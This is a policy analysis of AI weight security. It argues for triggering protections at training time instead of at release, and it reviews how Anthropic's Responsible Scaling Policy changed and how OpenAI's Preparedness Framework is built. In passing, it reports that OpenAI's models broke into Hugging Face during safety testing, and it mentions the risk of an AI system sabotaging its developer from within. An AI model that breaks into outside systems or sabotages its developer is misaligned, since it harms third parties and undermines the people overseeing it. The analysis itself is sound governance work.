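# Triggering weight security requirements at training time rather than at release

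## What weight security protects, and why its starting point matters

Weight security means preventing unauthorised people from copying or taking an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it. A rule on weight security has to state how strong the protection must be and when it must be in place: before training begins, when the model shows (or seems likely to show) a dangerous ability, when staff start using it, or when the company releases it. The timing matters because a working model can sit on a company's computers for months before any outsider gets to use it, and a thief can take it at any time during those months.

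### What a thief gets

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a weight is the strength of a connection between two units. During training, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The largest models often have trillions of weights, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation might affect the economy.

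Epoch AI treats weights as a non-rival good. Training is a fixed cost, and developing a leading system from scratch now takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the model is trained, the developer can copy its weights to any number of machines without further training. A thief can do the same without paying the fixed cost. The owner still has the file after the theft, so nothing is visibly missing.

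Once model weights have been copied, nobody can recall the copies. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and post it elsewhere. The developer cannot force a fix onto those copies. Stolen weights would pose similar risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and possibly worse ones, because a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company.

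A company that sells access to a model usually runs filters and monitoring on its own servers, and it also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. The filters and monitoring work only because every request passes through the company's machines. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If someone runs stolen weights on their own hardware, the company cannot filter or monitor their requests, and there is no account for it to ban.

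A stolen model file includes the model's trained refusals, but these can be removed. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. A thief could then redistribute the unconstrained version at scale, a danger that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among the reasons for better hardware protection.

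Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception, because it weakens the dangerous ability itself, and anyone who steals the model gets the weakened version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts such filtering at up to ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The filtering has to happen before the training run, which suggests why timing matters.

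### A model's life, from plan to release

During planning, before the large model has any weights, the developer chooses the data, the model's design and the amount of computing power, often after training small versions to see how the large one might turn out. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of voluntary practices, proposed that companies tell the authorities at this stage how much computing power they plan to use, what risks they infer from the small versions, and which dangerous abilities they predict.

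Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer saves checkpoints during the run, partly so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the progress made. Each checkpoint is a working model with the abilities it has gained so far, and *GATE* points out that developers can use one while training continues. A security team therefore has a growing series of files to guard, any of which may be worth stealing.

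**Post-training** shapes the model for its purpose through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), and it is mostly where the model learns to refuse harmful requests. A thief who takes the model at the end of pretraining gets its broad knowledge without those refusals. The UK government warned in 2023 that a model might be stolen before its developer had applied important safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A model can therefore become considerably more dangerous after pretraining ends.

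**Testing.** Company staff and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, often between rounds of post-training. Their results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. To find the most that someone could get a model to do, developers make "helpful-only" versions without trained safeguards and versions with extra training in areas such as biology. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of models inside AI companies, lists both among the models that may need stronger protection than the company's public products. Testing can also cause damage itself, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026 (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

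During internal deployment, staff use the model for their own work, increasingly for programming and AI research. This brings more people and programs into contact with the weights, and the model itself may have access to the systems that store them. Outsiders see little of this stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists vulnerability to theft among the risks of internal deployment and says policymakers lack the visibility to measure or govern those risks.

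**Release** is when the company offers the model to outsiders, either through a service or by publishing the weights. This may happen long after training. Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from the public for "4 months and counting" when *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared in 2026. Selected outsiders had access during that time through a limited programme, so a rule tied to release has to specify whether giving access to a few partners counts.

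### Five places to put the trigger

A trigger is the event that makes a security requirement binding. A hypothetical timetable shows why the choice of trigger matters. Pretraining starts on day 0, and the model first acquires a dangerous ability on day 40. The developer tests the model on days 30 and 60, staff start using it on day 120, and the developer releases it on day 210.

| Trigger | The duty binds when | What it leaves unprotected | Days of exposure in the example |
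|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | a run begins whose planned computing power or cost passes a figure | models that become dangerous below the figure | 0, if the run passes the figure |
| Forecast | the developer expects the model to reach a capability threshold | models that turn out abler than the forecast | 0, if the forecast is right |
| Measured capability | tests show, or cannot rule out, that the model has reached the threshold | checkpoints saved before the test, and models that nobody tests | 20 |
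| Internal deployment | staff begin to use the model | checkpoints from training and testing | 80 |
| Release | people outside the company get access | everything up to that day | 170 |

The figures for the later triggers are probably too low, because they assume the developer can add stronger protection the day the requirement takes effect. If doing so takes three months, the measured-capability trigger leaves the weights exposed for 110 days instead of 20, unless the developer stops the run and locks the files away. Even then, someone may already have stolen a checkpoint.

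Under a release trigger, careful testing also increases the risk of theft, even as it lowers the danger from customers, because the longer a company tests a model before releasing it, the longer the weights stay under the weaker protection.

Early triggers have the opposite problem. On day 0 there is no model to examine, so the developer may pay for strong protection for a model that turns out to be harmless. A forecast can help avoid some of that expense, but the developer then has to trust a prediction about a model that does not exist yet.

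### Measuring a run before the model exists

Start-of-training and forecast triggers need a measure of the model that is available in advance. The simplest is raw computing power, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. However, as algorithms improve, the same amount of raw computing power produces a much more capable model. Studies cited in *GATE* find that the amount needed to reach the same performance roughly halves every 9 to 16 months.

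Effective compute corrects for this. It multiplies the raw operations by the efficiency of the algorithms, and companies state the result as a multiple of a baseline model:

effective compute = raw operations × efficiency relative to the baseline

Suppose a developer trained a baseline model with 10²⁵ operations and, a year later, plans a run of 4 × 10²⁵. If algorithms now get 2.1 times as much out of each operation, the new run's effective compute is 8.4 times the baseline. If they get 2.83 times as much, it is 11.3 times the baseline. A security requirement that starts at ten times the baseline would apply to the run only under the second estimate.

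*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.1 a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 2.83. The paper also attributes 88% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, so an efficiency factor measured on small models may be wrong for a large one. Epoch AI acknowledges this limitation in its own use of the concept.

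A thief can also make up for some missing training by using more computation when running the model. The more cautious exchange rate in *GATE* equates a hundred times more computation per task with about ten times more training, within limits. A checkpoint that falls short of a threshold in the developer's tests might therefore pass it when run by someone with enough chips. A security requirement triggered by effective compute needs a margin for this.

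### The argument for an early date

In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which criticises safety policies built around testing before release. Such testing suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can endanger third parties while it is still inside the company. METR holds that "even storing a powerful AI's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat".

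Applied to theft, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Training produces the dangerous ability. From then on it is in the file, whether or not the developer has noticed.
2. A thief needs access to the file. The developer need not have released anything.
3. Protection added later covers only the copies the developer still controls, and does nothing about copies already taken.
4. The strongest protections take a long time to build.

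Adequate protection therefore has to be working before the first dangerous checkpoint exists, and the developer has to start building it even earlier.

A footnote in METR's post gives the best support for treating theft differently from other risks. If customers misuse a model, the company can withdraw the service and the misuse stops. If employees misuse it, the company can cut off their access. But if the company stops training, the weights remain, and so does the risk that someone steals them. (Deleting every copy would end the risk, though few companies will want to destroy something so expensive.)

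Because theft of the weights is irreversible, protection must be in place by the time a model gains a dangerous ability, but this alone does not mean the requirement must begin when training starts. A measured-capability trigger could also work if tests ran continuously and missed nothing, and if the company could tighten security overnight. Most of the disagreement about early dates is over how far actual testing and security upgrades fall short of those conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that coordinated effort could bring some improvements relatively quickly, while securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. A duty that requires only the quick measures can wait for a test result. If it also requires the slow ones, the developer has to begin well before the training run, relying on a forecast.

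Gaps in testing are another reason to trigger security requirements at training time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that companies may never evaluate some internal models, such as a variant of a public model used by a small research team. A requirement triggered by measured capability would not protect those models. The essay proposes an inventory of internal models, automatic triage to decide which need full testing, and a stronger default standard for any that pose more risk than the company's leading public model. This would be a large improvement on a release trigger, but it starts with models already in use inside the company, and a checkpoint can be worth stealing before anyone there uses it.

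METR recommends precautions at several points rather than a single trigger. It asks developers to forecast abilities before training, to test at least before widespread internal use, and to secure the weights they have before developing even more powerful models. It also compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and with builders of nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result. The comparison is fair about the order of events but weaker about knowledge, because a laboratory generally knows which pathogen it is about to handle, while an AI developer on day 0 has only an estimate of what the model will be able to do.

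It remains hard to say how likely theft is during the exposed period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is only modestly reassuring because a thief has every reason to keep quiet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places leading companies at about the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. In December 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026) reported that reviews had found insufficient protection against sophisticated attempts to steal weights. The nearest thing to a test of the theory is an unauthorised group's use of Mythos in April 2026, through access that a contractor held. It shows that outsiders can reach a model the public cannot, although the essay describes only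 access to the model and no theft of its weights.

### Where the argument is weaker

Theft matters less when anyone can download an equally able model for free. The danger a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose is usually called its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model in 2025 on one measure of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Moonshot, a Chinese company, claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 beats some leading closed models at certain tasks, but admits that it trails the best of them overall.

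For a developer well behind the frontier, strict security from the first day of training would mostly protect the developer's investment. If the requirement applies from the start of training to any model above a fixed threshold, it will cover more of these developers' models over time. Either the threshold needs regular revision, or the rule needs an exemption for models whose equals are already public.

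For frontier models, however, the same facts favor protecting weights during training. If a closed model's lead lasts less than a year, the four months Anthropic kept Mythos from the public are at least a third of that lead. A release trigger would leave the weights less protected in the months when a stolen copy is worth most. Benchmarks of general ability may also understate the lead in a particular dangerous skill, and small marginal risks that are each acceptable alone can add up to a large one.

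Securing weights early also does less to prevent harm that requires many users. METR grants that testing before release makes sense as the central safeguard if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, and it wants such testing to continue regardless. If thousands of small-time criminals would use a model for fraud, the company can address much of the problem at release by controlling who can use the service. Weight security helps there mainly against a thief who publishes the weights, which would give all those criminals a copy without safeguards. A state that has stolen a model for its own advantage has good reason not to share it. The case for securing weights early is therefore strongest for abilities that a single capable holder could use to do great harm, such as designing an advanced biological weapon or automating AI research.

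## Anthropic's policy: from a pause in training to a recommendation for the industry

Anthropic published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company writes the policy, its board approves changes, and no regulator enforces it. In early versions, Anthropic promised to stop training whenever its models became too dangerous for its security measures. It withdrew the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026. It now recommends the strongest protections for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone.

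### Version 1.0: security as a condition of training

The first version was modeled on biosafety levels, the US government's grades of precaution for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2023) called its own grades AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real power to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

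Each level had two sets of precautions. Deployment measures covered the risks of customers or employees using a model. Containment measures covered the risks of merely possessing one, such as a thief using it to build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could delay the deployment measures until someone used the model, but it needed the containment measures before training the model or storing its weights.

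For ASL-3, containment mostly meant weight security. Anthropic committed to securing the weights before it trained an ASL-3 model, so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It also planned to limit knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it, since someone who learns them can train a similar model without stealing the weights.

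Anthropic's definition of an ASL-3 model accounted for the possibility of theft. A model qualified if it had the dangerous ability at any stage of training, for instance after pretraining but before it had learned to refuse requests. It also qualified if someone could bring out the ability with extra post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Training a model to refuse requests did not change its classification, because a thief could almost certainly remove the refusals for less than that.

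To find out when a model was getting close, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements from post-training. It set the tests to give warning somewhat below the real danger level, with a safety margin that it later dropped. What followed a warning depended on the state of its security:

1. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, staff would activate them and training would continue.
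2. If they were not, training would stop while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write a better one before going on.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place.
4. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down access to the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

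Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford such a pause. It would also forecast a model's abilities before each training run, but the forecasts were only meant to inform executives and did not oblige the company to act. In the terms used earlier, version 1.0 was a measured-capability trigger with frequent measurements and a promise to pause.

Under this version, Anthropic judged the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained in a footnote that other companies' dangerous language models did not make its own acceptable. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

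Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that, in the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the promised safety margin. It judged the added risk minimal. Version 2.0, of October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The change is reasonable for the sake of better tests, but it also means that more checkpoints accumulate between them.

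### How version 2.2 worked

By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "ASL" had come to mean a set of safeguards instead of a class of models. Two capability thresholds required the ASL-3 Security Standard:

- CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic compared what funded attackers could achieve in up to a year with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.
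- AI R&D-4. The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely.

Two higher thresholds would probably require ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from states. A model would reach one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and the other if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would contain.

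The ASL-2 standard, which then applied to every Claude model, required security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 Security Standard required security that could stop most attackers of any kind, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not require protection against states that targeted Anthropic specifically, or against the ten or so non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security and closely related work to meet the ASL-3 standard.

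Testing had two stages. A quick preliminary check established whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if its effective compute, measured by its performance in risky domains, had risen fourfold, or if six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure post-training gains. A model that met either condition received a comprehensive assessment, which staff should ideally finish within about a month.

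In the comprehensive assessment, staff had to map the likely threats and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. They had to assume that the model could be stolen, so they tested versions without trained refusals and gave them the tools, prompts and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could use. They also informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round.

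Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold; otherwise, it would act as though the model had passed it. The company expected that there might be a long period in which nobody could show that a model was close to a threshold, but nobody could rule out the danger either. A weak or ambiguous test would therefore lead to more security than it would under a rule that required proof of danger.

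Some provisions applied before a model reached a threshold. If a model fell just short of one, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could set a limit below the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready. Anthropic also aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model could handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This ability served as a target for preparation because it tends to come before the dangerous ones.

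### The pause, and what ended it

Section 6.2 dealt with a model that needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic had it. The company could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up, such as moving the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare.

The section also covered other models still in training. Anthropic would monitor each pretraining run and compare the new model with the one whose security was not yet in place. If the new model became at least as capable, defined as having at least as much effective compute as the older model, Anthropic had to stop the run until it had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and shown that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

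Under footnote 13, Anthropic could restart training once it met the security standard, even if it had not met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. This follows from the distinction in version 1.0 between weight security, which is needed before the model has customers, and filters on customers' requests, which can wait until then.

A hypothetical case shows how the pause would have worked. Anthropic tests a finished model, A, and cannot rule out that it passes CBRN-3. Anthropic needs another 60 days to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, so in the interim staff move A's weights to an isolated network. On the same day, they start pretraining a larger model, B, which will reach four times A's effective compute over 80 days at a steady rate. B reaches A's effective compute on day 20, and Anthropic must pause training. Anthropic meets the security standard on day 60 and resumes the run, which finishes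 on day 120 instead of day 80. If the filters for customers are still not ready on day 60, Anthropic can resume training but cannot release B.

The pause costs 40 days. In return, Anthropic never holds a checkpoint of B that is abler than A under the weaker standard.

The rule worked less well for the first model to become dangerous. Suppose instead that A passes its tests comfortably, and that B acquires a dangerous ability on day 50, at 2.5 times A's effective compute. The next comprehensive assessment is due on day 80, at four times A's effective compute, and takes a month. Unless the Responsible Scaling Officer has ordered tests sooner, Anthropic learns of the danger on day 110, after 60 days in which the policy required only ASL-2 security for the weights.

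### The first use, and the insiders left out

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It adopted this stronger standard because it could no longer rule out that the model passed CBRN-3, although it had not concluded that the model did.

Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had made that standard easier to meet. Until 14 May, the ASL-3 Security Standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The term "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to an employee's permissions rather than their skill, and covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required robust controls against insiders who had neither.

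Anthropic reasoned from the harm it feared at each threshold. For CBRN-3, the danger is that many people will use a model without safeguards. They are more likely to gain access through a universal jailbreak, which broadly defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and few employees are in a position to steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, the danger is that an AI system will sabotage the company from within, which generally does not depend on theft.

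The argument about weapons leaves out the possibility that an employee posts the weights online. Large numbers of people would then have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix this as it can fix a jailbreak. Also, if neither threshold depends much on theft, it is hard to see why either should require the ASL-3 Security Standard at all.

Another difficulty is that the standard covers criminal groups but seemingly not a group that bribes an engineer with access to the weights. In Anthropic's favour, employees with legitimate access are among the hardest thieves to stop, and openly excluding them is better than falsely claiming to stop them. The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic's own page lists the change as a minor revision to a footnote, but it took effect about a week before the company first had to meet the standard. It is unknown whether Anthropic could have met the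 broader version.

The public evidence about how Anthropic protected Opus 4 during training is incomplete. In October 2024 Anthropic described the ASL-3 controls it planned. Access to the weights would be temporary and would require authorisation from more than one person, a written justification and a hardware security key. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Employees' computers would run only approved software, and fake model weights would serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place but did not say which, and it called the descriptions non-binding.

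The policy of 14 May 2025 still required only ASL-2 security for all of Anthropic's models at the time. Opus 4, which went on sale eight days later, had almost certainly finished pretraining by then, so it probably had to meet only that weaker standard for at least some time, although Anthropic may well have protected it better. Neither the policy nor the notes on its versions give the date when the company could no longer rule out CBRN-3, or the dates when particular controls began to cover the checkpoints. Anthropic had committed to publishing summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, so it could be required to secure the weights during training without having to tell the public until release.

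### Version 3: recommendations in place of the pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, it replaced its whole system of testing rules with version 3.0 of its policy.

The rewrite removed the unconditional promise to pause. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. It also removed the fourfold testing interval and the comparison of pretraining runs with earlier models.

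Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4, the fourth of RAND's five security levels, is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. The company's plans and its industry recommendations for weight security compare as follows.

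| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong case that theft will not make individuals and small teams significantly more dangerous; guard against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses | Security roughly in line with SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
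| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Ambitious research projects on security; logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems analyse for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, and protection from malicious insiders with the highest access |

The recommendation in the last row reverses Anthropic's position of May 2025. Anthropic now recommends controls that would restrain employees and contractors up to the chief executive, whereas its ASL-3 standard had not covered anyone who could request access to the weights. But the recommendation applies to more dangerous models, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

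The threshold for automated research is also high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, with the increase plausibly owing much to automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a 9-fold increase in effective scale. At double speed, the increase would be 81-fold. The July revision added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress constant. A company could then rely heavily on its models for research without triggering the recommendation for SL4.

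Anthropic now lists its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of planned improvements against which it grades itself. The company describes them as goals rather than hard commitments, but says it will try not to lower one merely because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic says that by April 2026 it had launched the security research projects that one goal called for, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

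#### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A contains the remaining promises, and the two that involve delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. (A third scenario, in which a rival introduces a better safeguard at reasonable cost, commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match it but not to delay.)

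This leaves out the most worrying case, a close race against a developer with weak precautions. It also leaves out a model that could help design new biological weapons but could not automate AI research, although Anthropic recommends SL4 for both abilities. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. If it is uncertain about competitors, Appendix A does not commit it to a delay, whereas version 2.2 tightened restrictions when a model's abilities were uncertain. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

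Version 3 gives outsiders more information about models before their release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. If it determines between reports that an internally deployed model could pose risks from sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must approve the report.

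As a protection against theft, the 30-day rule has two limits. It starts when Anthropic reaches its determination, so it does not cover checkpoints that are not yet in use. It also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. A new ability in that area requires a separate analysis only once the public can use the model, although a thief could steal the model months earlier. The regular Risk Reports may fill part of the gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on unreleased models and a section on weight security, which appears among the measures for blocking misbehaviour by the company's own AI systems.

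### Whether one developer can bear the cost alone

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem. The public faces the combined risk from every AI developer, so if one developer pauses to improve its precautions and the others carry on, that risk falls only a little. The developer that paused falls behind, does less useful safety research and loses influence over policy, while the least careful companies set the pace. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

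The argument predates 2026. A footnote to version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In 2023 the company had treated competitors' recklessness as irrelevant to its own standard except in an emergency, but version 3 makes it a central consideration.

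Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, supported the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post in an AI newsletter, thezvi writes that Karnofsky considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. This view has some merit, because a company that writes precise rules years ahead will get some of them wrong, and Anthropic had already found its testing schedule and some of its prescribed methods unworkable.

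The collective-action argument is much better as a case against pausing than as a case against security. Suppose three developers hold equally dangerous models, and that each faces a 10% chance of a catastrophic theft in a given year with ordinary security and a 2% chance with strong security. The figures are invented, and the thefts are independent of one another. The chance of at least one such theft is 27.1% if all three have ordinary security:

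1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

If one developer strengthens its security, the chance falls by 6.5 percentage points to 20.6%, and if all three do, it falls to 5.9%. Joint action is far better, but a developer acting alone makes things worse only if the cost or delay does more harm than the reduction in risk prevents.

Good security also helps careful developers keep their lead. Anthropic argues that these developers need to stay at the frontier, but anyone who steals their best model reaches the frontier immediately. If a developer advances quickly with weak security, the reckless competitors it wants to stay ahead of may get its model through theft.

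The best answer to these objections is that the strongest protections may take years to build. If a leading developer has to finish them before it can train its next model, the security requirement becomes a long pause, and the argument about falling behind applies in full. The earlier the developer starts the work, the more of this delay it can avoid. In 2023 Anthropic promised to plan for a pause and to build security ahead of need, and a developer that does both has less to lose when it reaches a threshold. Version 3 keeps some of that preparation in the roadmap but removes the penalty for finishing late.

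Other critics are more concerned about trust. Thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own, but objects that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. Breaking them makes later agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. If the company best known for caution cannot keep such a commitment, others have little reason to make one. This objection bears on the collective-action argument because parties usually solve such problems by making promises that the others can believe.

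In a second post, thezvi reads version 3 as a plan of action without binding commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and decides for itself what counts as a strong argument. He also finds it odd that a company would call certain protections necessary for the whole industry and not try very hard to meet them itself, at least while it is in the lead. Anthropic could reply that it aspires to meet them but won't guarantee that it will. A guarantee would be more useful than an aspiration for predicting how well the weights will be protected during the next training run.

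Anthropic may have activated part of this policy in November 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written item on a Swedish news site, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had done so on the eve of its stock market listing. It also relayed a claim that Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator now described its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development as met. This evidence is second-hand and needs caution. If the claim is right, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, its recommendation of SL4 applies, and the promises in Appendix A depend on what it knows about its competitors.

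On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay of about six weeks would give it time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up new computing systems that better protect the weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

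Anthropic, a leading developer, put security work ahead of a training run without a legal duty to do so and without waiting for its rivals to do the same. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei did not tie the delay to any particular incident and would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. He called a six-week delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors evidently did not treat the announcement as a disaster. However, one day's trading cannot measure the harm from falling behind, and Amodei described the delays as costly.

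The episode weakens the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. It does not show that a company could wait for SL4, which may take far longer than six weeks. Anthropic also chose to pause at a time that suited it, amid what *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes as mounting criticism from the AI safety community. A different chief executive, or the same one in a closer race, could choose differently.

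Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the rule Anthropic set for itself in 2023, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

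## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the GPT-6 Astra case

OpenAI published its voluntary policy on dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Like Anthropic's policy, it relies on tests of what a model can do, but it requires some protections before release and others during development. In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the development rules in earnest because it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the framework's top level in cybersecurity.

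### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

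In cybersecurity, a High model can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. A Critical model can, without human guidance, either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits), or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

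The framework distinguishes safeguards against malicious customers and misbehaving models from security controls, which protect the company's systems and the weights. At High, the safeguards against misuse must be in place before outsiders get the model. The security controls must be in place earlier, because the framework requires them for High models "as they are developed". This phrase is easy to miss because the framework's table of requirements gives no date for High security, and the appendix that lists the controls introduces them as a response to the risks of deployment. OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also summarizes High as a set of safeguards needed before deployment.

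For self-improvement, the table requires only security controls at High. OpenAI reasons that it must have made real progress on security by then, because it will need much more at Critical.

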